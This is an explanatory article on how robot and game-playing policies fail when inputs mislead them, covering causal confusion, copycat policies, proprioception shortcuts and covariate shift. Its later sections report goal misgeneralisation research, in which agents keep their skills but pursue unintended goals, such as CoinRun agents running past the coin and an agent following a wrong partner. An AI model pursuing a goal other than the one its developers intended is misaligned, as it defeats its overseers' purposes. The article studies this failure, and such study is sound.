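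The maze result is sensitive to simulation settings. In a January 2025 preprint of the study, the agents evolved what the researchers called compound-type eyes. In the published version, which used different settings, the eyes look more like those of strepsipterans, insects whose eyes have several photoreceptors in each unit. In both versions, the agents evolved many simple eyes spread around the body, so this finding is more robust than the resemblance to a particular animal.

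Lauren Sumner-Rooney, an evolutionary biologist who was not involved in the study, thinks the approach comes closer to real biology than older models, which simulated vision separately from an animal's other abilities (O'Grady, *Why have so many different eyes evolved?*). Tiwary says nobody can recover every detail of how evolution happened (MIT, *A “scientific sandbox” lets researchers explore the evolution of vision systems*). The method may be easier to apply to cameras for robots and drones, because engineers can build the design and measure whether it works.

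### What the best design depends on

None of these studies supports choosing a sensor by how much it shows. The fixed camera had a wider view than the wrist camera but usually did worse when conditions changed, and spacecraft with all three sensors did worse than those with the right two. No single design was best everywhere.

The best sensor design can depend on the task, even when the robot's body stays the same. Atanov and colleagues compared designs on two tasks for the same simulated robot. Designs that did well on one task generally did well on the other, but a few did well on only one. An engineer who optimises a robot's sensors for standing still may therefore have to repeat the work if the robot later has to walk.

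The best training settings can depend on the sensor too. In *The Introspective Agent*, Pratt, Weihs and Farhadi (2022) trained a simulated predator and its prey together in an arena with obstacles. They varied how far the predator could see and its discount factor, which sets how heavily future rewards count. A predator with a factor of 0.99 caught twice as many prey as one with 0.90 when both could see across the whole arena, 1.48 times as many with medium vision and 0.95 times as many with short vision. Testing only short vision would have missed the benefit of the higher discount factor.

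The range of training conditions limits what any automatic search over sensor designs can find. The two cameras on Hsu and colleagues' real robot each led to 85% success under the training conditions. An algorithm that ranked designs by that score would have rated the cameras equally, although the wrist camera was far better at new table heights. It could select the wrist camera for that advantage only if training included tables of different heights. Otherwise, an engineer who expects the height to change has to choose it.

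## When does an extra observation make a policy worse?

An extra observation cannot lower the best return a policy could achieve, because a policy can ignore it. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SleepWalking*, a study of walking robots, prove this in one step. Let $\pi(a \mid o)$ be any policy that uses the observation $o$, and let $y$ be the extra input. Define a second policy by

$$\pi^+(a \mid o, y) = \pi(a \mid o).$$

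A policy that receives an extra observation $y$ can ignore it and take the same actions with the same probabilities as a policy without it, so every return that was possible without $y$ is still possible with it. If $J^*$ is the best achievable return for a given set of inputs, then $J^*_{O,Y} \ge J^*_O$.

Trained policies often get worse with an extra input all the same, as the spacecraft with the counting sensor did. The inequality compares the best policies that exist, and Pan and colleagues note that it guarantees nothing about the policy that training produces. In behavioural cloning the gap is easy to see. Training chooses the policy with the lowest prediction error on an expert's recordings:

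$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\,\sim\,\text{expert}}\big[\ell(\pi(o), a)\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures how far the policy's action is from the expert's. The return in deployment depends on different observations, namely the ones that the policy's own actions lead to. An extra input can lower the prediction error and the return at the same time. The recordings are also limited, so many policies fit them about equally well, and each extra input adds new ones that fit the recordings but fail elsewhere.

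### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. Two identical networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Network A receives images showing the dashboard and the view through the windscreen, and network B receives the same images with the dashboard masked. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network A can predict braking very well from the light, because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. On the road, the light comes on only after the network itself has braked, so network A doesn't brake for a pedestrian. Network B does, because without the light it had to learn to predict braking from the pedestrian.

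In the recordings, the light and the braking go together because both depend on what was happening a moment earlier:

$$\text{light}_t \leftarrow \text{braking}_{t-1} \leftarrow \text{pedestrian}_{t-1} \rightarrow \text{pedestrian}_t \rightarrow \text{braking}_t$$

Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. No arrow leads from the light to the current braking, but the two are still correlated because the previous state and action influence both. De Haan and colleagues call this common cause a confounder.

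Causal inference has a notation for the difference. $P(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$ is the probability of braking in recordings where the light is on, which is high. $P(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$ is the probability of braking if someone switches the light on by hand, which is no higher than usual, since the light doesn't cause the driver to brake. A deployed policy sets the light through its own actions, so the second probability is the relevant one, but cloning fits the policy to the first. Causal confusion is the failure that occurs when a cloned policy relies on an input that predicts the expert's actions without causing them.

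To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in five simulated tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a one-legged robot hop, and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the games, they printed the previous action on the screen as a small number. In the other two tasks, they appended it to the list of readings and gave the comparison policies random noise in its place. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

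All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Policies that didn't observe the previous action earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Those that did observe it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy that observed the previous action had lower prediction error but scored fewer points.

In these experiments, the researchers added the misleading input themselves. They also reproduced results from another team, which had trained networks to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V from an overhead image, with or without the car's past positions.

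| Input | Prediction error | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with the history predicted the expert better, but it drove just over half as far as the network without it and needed more than twice as many interventions. The counts of interventions and collisions varied widely, so their exact ratios mean little. A record of past positions is an input that an engineer would naturally give a driving policy, not one added to make it fail.

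### Why copying the last action scores well

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, traced many such failures to policies that repeat the expert's previous action. Suppose a 100-step recording shows a driver braking at a red light for 60 steps, then accelerating for 40 after it turns green. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes, so it predicts 99% of the actions correctly. A policy that looks at the traffic light but misreads it in 3% of the images predicts only 97% correctly.

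Training therefore favours the copying policy, which would also score better on a test with other recordings of the same kind. On the road, however, the previous action is the policy's own. The copying policy starts with the brake on, repeats that action at every step and never moves. The policy that sometimes misreads the light drives off almost as soon as the light turns green.

Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem and expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the policy can work out the previous action from its inputs. Two consecutive images are often enough for that, because they show how the car has just moved. With a single image the policy cannot copy, but it also cannot tell how fast the car in front is going. Engineers who built an off-road robot warned in 2006 that a network trained on several frames would just continue the current turn, and that "the robot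 would simply turn in circles" (quoted by Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues in *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*).

To look for copying, Wen and colleagues cloned experts on six simulated robots, giving each clone its two latest observations. They trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone. On all six robots, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For the simulated humanoid, the squared error was 0.018 for the clone and 0.693 for the expert. Clones that were more predictable relative to their experts also tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. One two-legged walker fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some clones for the running robot HalfCheetah never started moving.

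Their remedy needs only the recordings. One part of the network turns the two observations into a code $e_t$, and another turns the code into an action. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action $a_{t-1}$ from the code, while the code is trained to make that prediction fail. The correct next action is usually the same as the previous one, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs. The adversary therefore also receives the current action $a_t$, so training removes only the information about the previous action that the current action doesn't already provide. This raises the conditional entropy $H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t)$, which measures the remaining uncertainty about the previous action. Combined with an information bottleneck like the one Hsu and colleagues put on their fixed camera, this method improved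 performance considerably on a range of tasks.

### A robot arm that did better without its own position

A robot's proprioception can mislead a policy in the same way a brake light can. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a real robot arm to pick up a pen and put it in a holder. They fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained robot model, on 300 demonstrations, about five hours of data. The table was always 80 centimetres high in training, and they then tested the policy with it at 72 and 90 centimetres. Every version of the policy also had an overhead camera.

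| Inputs | 80 cm (training) | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal wrist camera, with proprioception | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Same, with the height reading shifted to match the table | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| Same, trained with up to 5 cm of noise in the height reading | 30/30 | 24/30 | 11/30 |
| Normal wrist camera, no proprioception | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |
| Two wide-angle wrist cameras, no proprioception | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |

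With the table fixed, the gripper is always at about the same height when it should close on the pen, so a policy can learn to act on that height and make little use of the images. The second row is the best evidence that this happened, because the policy went from complete failure to complete success when the researchers corrected one number by the change in the table's height.

The last row differs from the first in both the cameras and the proprioception, but Zhao and colleagues also compared policies that all had the wide-angle cameras. Across the two new heights, those with proprioception never succeeded, and those without it succeeded in 98% of attempts. Proprioception therefore caused the failure, and the wider view explains most of the remaining improvement at 90 centimetres, from 17 successes to 29. Two other kinds of network also never succeeded at the new heights with proprioception,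 and succeeded in 93% and 87% of attempts without it.

Removing proprioception also helped with changes other than height. It raised success from 0 to 58% when the researchers moved the pen holder sideways by 5 or 10 centimetres, from 18% to 83% in a shirt-folding task with the arms moved by 15 centimetres, and from 12% to 78% in a task where a robot fetched a bottle from a refrigerator that had been shifted. Under training conditions, policies with and without proprioception did about equally well on all five real tasks, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

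More varied demonstrations helped surprisingly little. The researchers collected 30 demonstrations at each centimetre of table height from 75 to 84, but the policy with proprioception still succeeded in only 12% of attempts at table heights of 72 and 90 centimetres, outside that range.

Removing proprioception worked only if the policy's actions were relative movements of the gripper, such as "two centimetres down". An instruction to go to a particular height is wrong once the table has moved, even if the wrist camera's image is the same. Relative changes in joint angles fail because the same change moves the gripper differently depending on how the arm is already bent, and a policy without proprioception does not receive that information. With each of the three other action formats tested, the policy succeeded every time at the training height but never at a new height or with the holder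 moved.

The cameras also had to show everything the task required. With only the overhead camera, the policy without proprioception succeeded in 22% of attempts at new table heights. One normal wrist camera raised this to 87%, and two wide-angle ones raised it to 98%. Once the policy had the two wide-angle cameras, the overhead camera made it worse. With the table at 100 centimetres, the policy failed every time with the overhead camera and succeeded every time without it. This fits Hsu and colleagues' explanation of why wrist cameras work better at new table heights.

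Without proprioception, the policy depended more on how things looked. Zhao and colleagues report that the policy may need more fine-tuning for a new background, and that on two-armed robots an idle arm sometimes moved unexpectedly.

### When proprioception helps

Proprioception helps some robot policies, so it would be wrong to conclude that robots should do without it. *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier robot models with opposite results. HPT's developers found that combining proprioception with vision clearly helped, while Octo's found that it generally made policies worse.

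Lu and colleagues tested when adding joint readings to vision makes a policy worse. They ran a vision-only policy on a simulated assembly task and let a policy with both inputs take over for ten steps at a time. The switch made almost no difference during steady movements, but success dropped noticeably when the robot had to change its movement, for instance to locate the base for the part it was holding. The robot needs vision most at these changes because joint readings don't show where an object is.

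They attribute this to how the network learns. It processes the two inputs separately and sums their contributions to the action. As a gripper closes, its opening is one number that changes steadily, while only a few pixels of the image change. The proprioceptive part therefore reduces the training error quickly, which leaves little error for the visual part to learn from. Their remedy estimates the probability $\rho$ that each step is part of a change of movement, then multiplies the update to the proprioceptive part by $\lambda(1-\rho)$, where $\lambda$ sets the overall strength. When $\rho$ is close to 1, the proprioceptive part hardly learns from that step and the visual part has to account for the action.

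| Simulated task | Vision only | Both inputs | Both, with adjusted updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing an object | 91.8% | 78.4% | 94.2% |
| Pushing an object past a wall | 63.2% | 54.4% | 73.6% |
| Threading | 43.6% | 33.2% | 53.0% |
| Bin picking, unfamiliar object positions | 59% | 32% | 67% |

The last two columns have the same inputs, so the information in the proprioceptive readings was not itself harmful. Threading requires precise movements, and the wall partly hides the target, so in both tasks the readings provide information that the images lack. On the wall task, randomly blanking out the proprioceptive readings during training did better than the adjustment, at 79.2%.

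These experiments do not show whether the same adjustment would have worked for the arm that put pens in a holder. Lu and colleagues changed the positions of objects but not the height of the table, and the gripper always started from the same place. At a new table height, the proprioceptive readings fall outside the range in the training data. There is better evidence for removing the input when an engineer expects such changes, though the need for precision in a fixed workspace is a reason to keep it.

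### Telling a policy where its camera is

Leaving out an input can also cause a policy to rely on a misleading cue. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained policies on images from cameras in many positions around a simulated robot. To move the gripper towards a cube, a policy has to relate the image to the robot's coordinates, and that relation depends on the camera's position and orientation. A policy that isn't given these has to infer them from the image.

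Jiang and colleagues found that policies often inferred the camera's position from the background. When the robot was fixed in place on the table, the table and floor showed where the camera was relative to the robot. When the researchers moved the robot on the table and the table on the floor, those clues no longer worked, and the policy that wasn't given the camera's position did worse on all six tasks.

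The researchers gave the policy the camera's position and orientation in a form that matches the image. Each pixel shows whatever lies along one line through space, and six numbers describe that line: its direction $d$ and the cross product $p \times d$, where $p$ is any point on the line. The policy received these numbers along with each pixel's colour. The researchers tested three kinds of network on six tasks, and success rose in all 18 cases. For lifting a cube, the three networks' success rates rose from 33.6% to 60.6%, from 29.1% to 51.1% and from 19.6% to 54.4%. Some gains were tiny, such as from 2.0% to 2.4% on an assembly task. Supplying the same information as a single compact code brought no visible benefit.

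Unlike the arm's height reading, the camera's position varied during training, and the policy needed it to interpret the image. Each demonstration used three or four cameras, and at least one was moved before the next demonstration. The policy therefore could not use the camera's position to infer the stage of the expert's movement, as it could use the gripper's height when the table never moved.

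### Causal confusion or covariate shift?

Researchers agree that cloned policies can fail in these ways, but they disagree about the cause. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that most cases of so-called causal confusion are really covariate shift, a difference between the distributions of the policy's inputs in training and in deployment. A cloned policy's errors can take it to states that the expert rarely or never visited, where it makes more errors (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

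Suppose a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step in familiar states, and that after its first error it is lost and errs at every remaining step. An error at step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps then costs $T - t + 1$ wrong steps, so for small $\epsilon$ the expected total is about

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T - t + 1) \approx \frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, that is about 5 wrong steps per episode. A policy that recovers immediately from each error makes only $\epsilon T = 0.1$ wrong steps. When an input reveals the previous action, an error also appears in the next input and can directly cause another. For example, a car that brakes by mistake may keep braking because its input shows that it just braked.

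Spencer and colleagues object to the word "causal" because the policies in de Haan and colleagues' experiments observed the previous action. No hidden variable distorted the relation between the inputs and the expert's action. Given all the inputs, the expert's action has the same probability whether the inputs arose naturally or an experimenter set them, so $P(a \mid do(s)) = P(a \mid s)$. With unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, cloning would learn the right policy. In the traffic example, the recordings would include many moments when the light was green and the last action was to brake, and the driver would accelerate in all of them. On this view, the failure comes from having too little data or a network that cannot represent the expert.

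Spencer and colleagues also repeated some of the experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different networks. On seven standard control tasks with 25 demonstrations each, plain cloning nearly always scored within the expert's range of variation. It scored 3,258 on Hopper, compared with the expert's 3,554, and 4,605 on HalfCheetah, compared with the expert's 4,487. These results weaken the claim that an extra input reliably ruins a cloned policy on such benchmarks, though Spencer and colleagues take them mainly as proof that the benchmarks are too easy for the failures seen in real driving to appear.

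The two accounts lead to different remedies. If the policy does worse because it mistakes which inputs influence the expert, it should stop using the ones that don't. To identify the inputs to keep, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could act with any subset of its inputs switched off. They then tried different subsets in the environment and kept the one that earned the most reward. On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, this identified the correct inputs within tens of episodes. Images first had to be compressed into a few dozen numbers, each ideally describing one thing, because switching off a number that mixes a cause with a distraction removes both. Asking an expert which action was right also worked on the two simpler tasks, with far fewer questions than DAgger needed, but it failed on the Atari games.

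If the cause is covariate shift, the policy can keep its inputs, and training should instead match the states that the policy will actually reach. Spencer and colleagues distinguish cases by difficulty. If the network can represent the expert exactly, more data is enough. If it can't, and the expert never visited some of the states that the policy reaches, an expert has to supply the right actions there, as in DAgger. In between are problems where the network is imperfect but the expert visited every relevant state at least occasionally. For these, they propose running the policy in a simulator and weighting each recorded step by

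$$\frac{\text{how often the policy visits the state}}{\text{how often the expert visits it}}.$$

In the 100-step traffic example, the driver spends one step at a green light with the brake still on, while the copying policy spends 40 steps there, so the one recorded step it gets wrong is counted 40 times. The steps in which the driver is already moving get zero weight because the copying policy never reaches them. The copying policy's weighted error is 40%, while the policy that reads the light still has an error of about 3%, so training now selects the better policy. Spencer and colleagues prove that such weighting can keep the total error proportional to $T$ instead of $T^2$, but they had no suitable benchmark to show the benefit on.

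A confounder missing from the inputs can make a policy fail even with unlimited data. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) describes two such cases. One is noise that persists from one step to the next, which has hampered learning for autonomous helicopters. The other is a context that the learner does not observe, as in self-driving.

Much of the dispute is therefore about when to use the word "causal". Both sides agree that the policy relies on an input that predicts the expert's actions well in the recordings and badly once the policy is in control. The experiment with the pens supports parts of each account. Removing the misleading input worked, as de Haan and colleagues' account predicts. But the arm failed because somebody had moved the table, not because of a feedback loop of its own errors. Reweighting the demonstrations would not have helped, because none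 of them showed the table at the new heights.

A newer case looks at first as if more data could not fix it. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, add a small correction module to a large robot model that they leave unchanged. The large model proposes an action $a_b$, and a human operator takes over when necessary and performs $a_h$. The module learns to output the difference, $a_h - a_b$, which is then added to later proposals. It seems natural to give the module the proposal $a_b$ as an input. But if $\Delta$ is the module's output, its error is

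$$\Delta - (a_h - a_b) = (a_b + \Delta) - a_h.$$

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that imitates the operator's whole action. Because the module receives the proposal $a_b$, it can subtract it exactly and replace it with its own action. Training the module is then the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch, which is much harder for a small network with little data than learning a correction.

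In a simulated task that involved sticking a soft pad onto a target area, the large model alone succeeded in 57.5% of attempts. Adding a correction module that received the size of the model's proposed movement, but not the movement itself, raised success to 95.0%. The size alone is not enough for the module to cancel the movement. With a module that received the full proposal, success fell to 40.0%, often because the gripper hovered over the target making small adjustments until time ran out. The pad's average coverage of the target was still better than with the large model alone, at 50.9% compared with 39.3%.

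Guo and colleagues say that no amount of data removes this shortcut. More data can't remove the equivalence they prove, but the equivalence alone does not make the policy bad. With enough demonstrations and a large enough network, a clone of the operator would perform well. Spencer and colleagues' explanation, limited data and an inadequate network, fits the failure at least as well as causal confusion does. Guo and colleagues regard the wider problem as unsolved under either name, because no specific fix has been shown to carry over from one case to another.

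### Why reinforcement learning is less exposed

In reinforcement learning, the policy's own actions generate its training data. A car that copies its last action stays stopped when the light turns green during training and earns little reward, so the algorithm makes that behaviour less likely. The training data also includes what happens after the policy's mistakes, which an expert's recordings may never show.

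Pan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train robots to climb stairs without a camera. The robots' observations included the previous action, the same input that de Haan and colleagues had added to make their policies worse. A simple linear model could recover the previous action almost perfectly from near the network's output, so the network had kept that information, yet the robots still climbed real stairs. An extra input could also help. In simulation, a robot with a map of the terrain's height peaked at an average difficulty level of 5.9, while the best robot without one reached 5.5.

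Reinforcement learning corrects only mistakes that reduce reward during training. If the table never moves, no training method penalises a policy for relying on the gripper's height. However, Hsu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a simulated arm with a wrist camera at a single table height, and the policy still worked well under changed conditions even though it received the gripper's position. Random exploration may have helped by showing it many combinations of gripper position and image that a skilled demonstrator would never produce.

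An extra input can also slow reinforcement learning without misleading the final policy, as the horizontal position did for Kim and Ha's hopper. Reinforcement learning agents trained to play games have relied on cues that predicted reward throughout training but not afterwards.

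## Why do agents that master their training fail when a familiar cue changes?

An agent may observe two cues that always change together during training. It earns the same reward whichever one it acts on, so training does not favour the one that matters. An agent that relies on the other cue can do very well until the two stop changing together.

### Two cues, one reward

In the video game Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball back across the screen. Suppose that in training the opponent's paddle is always level with the ball. The agent earns a reward of 1 for moving its own paddle to the ball's height and 0 otherwise. One policy follows the ball and another follows the opponent's paddle.

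| Ball | Opponent's paddle | Occurs in training? | Reward for following the ball | Reward for following the paddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Low | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| High | Low | No | 1 | 0 |
| Low | High | No | 1 | 0 |

If two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ take the same actions with the same probabilities on every observation that occurs in training, they produce the same episodes with the same probabilities. Their expected returns are therefore equal:

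$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi_1) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi_2).$$

This is true for any reward function, including one that describes the task perfectly, and more episodes of the same kind don't change it.

The four rows of the table are four different observations, so this is not aliasing. A policy that follows the ball handles all four, but the agent never experiences the last two during training.

Something other than reward therefore determines which policy training finds. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect networks to favour cues that are simpler to extract or occur more often than the reward itself. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that chance also plays a part, for example through the network's random starting weights.

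### Reading the opponent's paddle

Real Pong agents do something close to this. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues noticed it while testing agents whose decisions people can read (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024). These agents receive a list of the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. In Pong, the tree based its choice on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball.

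The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues had a random agent play for 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the paddle and the ball. They suggest that the paddle may even be the more reliable cue, because the ball flickers on the screen.

They then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. In the normal game, their readable agents and ordinary image-based networks averaged about 16 to 17 points out of a possible 21. With the opponent hidden, both dropped to the level of random play.

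Hiding the opponent doesn't remove information an agent needs to play well, because the ball and the agent's own paddle provide enough. To fix the failure, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the readable agents. These agents averaged 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play when the opponent was invisible.

### What an importance map leaves out

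An importance map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. For the image-based Pong agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. This looked reassuring, because a person would watch the same three things.

A simple made-up policy shows why the maps were misleading. Let $b$, $e$ and $p$ be the heights of the ball, the opponent's paddle and the agent's paddle. The agent moves up when $m$ is positive and down when it is negative, where

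$$m = 0.2\,(b - p) + 0.8\,(e - p).$$

A change in any of the three heights changes $m$, so an importance map would highlight all three objects. In training $e = b$, so the formula reduces to $m = b - p$, the same rule as a policy that follows only the ball. If the opponent's paddle stops 50 pixels above where the ball arrives, the agent's paddle settles where $m = 0$, 40 pixels above the ball. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it misses.

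The map correctly indicates that the ball affects the action, but it doesn't show how the policy combines the ball's height with the other two. It also doesn't show what the policy would do if the ball and the opponent separated, which can only be tested by separating them.

### Easier games, lower scores

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) did this for Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, using HackAtari, their collection of more than 224 variations of over 33 games. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes values in memory while a game runs. To freeze the opponent in Pong, for example, it checks the ball's horizontal speed and holds the opponent's paddle still whenever the ball is moving towards the agent.

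Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games. Most of the agents had trained for 200 million frames, and none had practised on the variations. Most of the variations should make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. Earlier tests had often made games harder, so a lower score might have reflected only the added difficulty.

To check that the variations were easy, the researchers recruited people online and kept the results of 128 who had played properly throughout. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a variation of it for 15. Average scores rose on 13 of the 15 games in this part of the study.

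The table gives typical scores before and after the change. IMPALA, like PPO, is a reinforcement learning method.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent frozen | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite, ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
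| Kangaroo, no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

A variation can also change the score that random play earns, so Blüml and colleagues subtract the random score $R$ from the agent's score $M$ before comparing:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{new}}) - (M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}})}{|M_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{old}}|}.$$

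A change of −100% means the agent has become no better than random. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, the change was −98% for PPO and −37% for people.

IMPALA held up best among the ordinary image-based agents. Its average across the variations was still above the level of expert human players, although it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. Delfosse and colleagues' readable agents had the smallest overall drop, at 20%. New colours hardly affected agents that received a list of objects, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the type of network and input mattered more than the training algorithm.

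The comparison with people is somewhat uneven. They all played the variation last, after about half an hour with the original game, so practice may account for some of their improvement. They also started from a low level, losing at Pong by about 15 points on average. Neither fact explains why the PPO agents went from beating the Pong opponent easily to scoring below the human beginners.

A drop in score also doesn't prove that an agent relied on the wrong cue. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to learn to punch monkeys, as the reward favoured, and this strategy earns nothing once the monkeys are gone. In Breakout, a red ball may produce an image that the network can't interpret. Researchers have to look at what the agent does after the change to tell these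 cases apart.

### Running past the coin

The game CoinRun generates a new level for each episode. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the level and earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. In a study first posted in 2021, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

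The coin was visible and looked the same as in training, so the sensor didn't cause the failure. The reward didn't cause it either, since only the coin had ever earned points.

Agents missed the coin much less often when it was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and raising that share helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found that more varied training prevented the failure.

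As little as 2% was enough because there was no reward for ignoring the coin, so even a small difference in points consistently favoured going to it. A policy that always runs to the end misses at most 10 points in one level out of fifty, an average of 0.2 points per level.

The coin in the training levels coincided with at least two other cues, the wall and the right-hand end of the level. To find out which one the agents used, Langosco and colleagues let them pass through the wall. All 114 times that an agent reached the wall, the agent kept going right. The critic, which estimates future reward, had trained with the policy on the same levels but relied on a different cue. Its estimates were highest next to the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them.

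In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward was the same for either goal.

### Lost skills and misdirected skills

Langosco and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can fail under new conditions. In a capability failure, the agent no longer does anything useful, like a robot that gets stuck in a corner. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, as the CoinRun agents did.

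Shah and colleagues produced both failures in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. During training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still steered skilfully past the obstacles, but it followed the partner, was penalised repeatedly and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

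This agent even received its past rewards as an observation, so it could have detected that the partner was wrong. But in training, following the partner had always led to the right spheres, and the agent had no practice at abandoning a partner after a penalty.

Langosco and colleagues also give a mathematical test for goal misgeneralisation. It compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent took:

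$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The sum on the left is the probability of the path if the agent was pursuing some goal $R$, averaged over the possible goals. The sum on the right is its probability if the agent was following some rule $d$ not optimised for any goal. The weights $\eta$ are how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. If the agent earns little reward but the goal explanation is more probable, the failure counts as goal misgeneralisation.

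The probability that an agent is pursuing a goal can be calculated. In a small grid maze, it was above 99.9% for an agent that walked to where the goal used to be, and about 7% for an agent that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues use a broader definition that doesn't require reinforcement learning. The model's behaviour must fit a goal other than the intended one, but the model must still have the skills for the intended task, meaning that a little extra training would bring them out. A goal here only describes behaviour, so the model doesn't have to represent or want anything.

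One example is a 280-billion-parameter language model. Its prompt contained ten worked arithmetic problems, each with two unknown variables, and in every one the model asked the user for the missing values before answering. When a new problem had no unknowns, the model still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?". Every correct example had included a question, though asking was useful only because values were missing.

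### Relevant and irrelevant parts of an observation

Some failures occur when only the appearance of the environment changes. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the observation in a game level $\theta$ as

$$o = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big).$$

The agent sees each state $s$ as an image $h(f(s), g_\theta(s))$. The function $f$ provides what the agent needs and is the same in every level, while $g_\theta$ adds irrelevant details, such as the background, and differs between levels. The underlying states, actions and rewards are the same in every level. Observational overfitting occurs when a policy depends on $g_\theta(s)$ and therefore does worse in a level with a different $\theta$.

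In their example from the game Sonic the Hedgehog, importance maps highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen and the clouds in the background, both of which change as the player progresses. An importance map is more useful here than in Pong. The timer should hardly affect the next move, so highlighting it is a warning sign. In Pong, both a sound policy and an unsound one may depend on the ball, so a map that highlights it does little to tell them apart.

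The CoinRun failure doesn't fit this description, because the coin's position belongs to the relevant part of the observation. Moving the coin changes the starting state, while a new background changes only the observation function. Both failures can arise because relevant and irrelevant features varied together in training. (A limited set of levels also leaves the agent uncertain about what a new level will be like, which is a separate problem.)

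### More camera viewpoints, no success

Large robot models face the same problem. Their training data often combines many smaller datasets, each from a different laboratory with its own cameras, backgrounds and tasks. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three models trained on Open X-Embodiment, one such combined dataset with more than a million episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three picked up a Coke can instead. The Coke can task appeared in only one of the smaller datasets, and the spoon task came from a different one.

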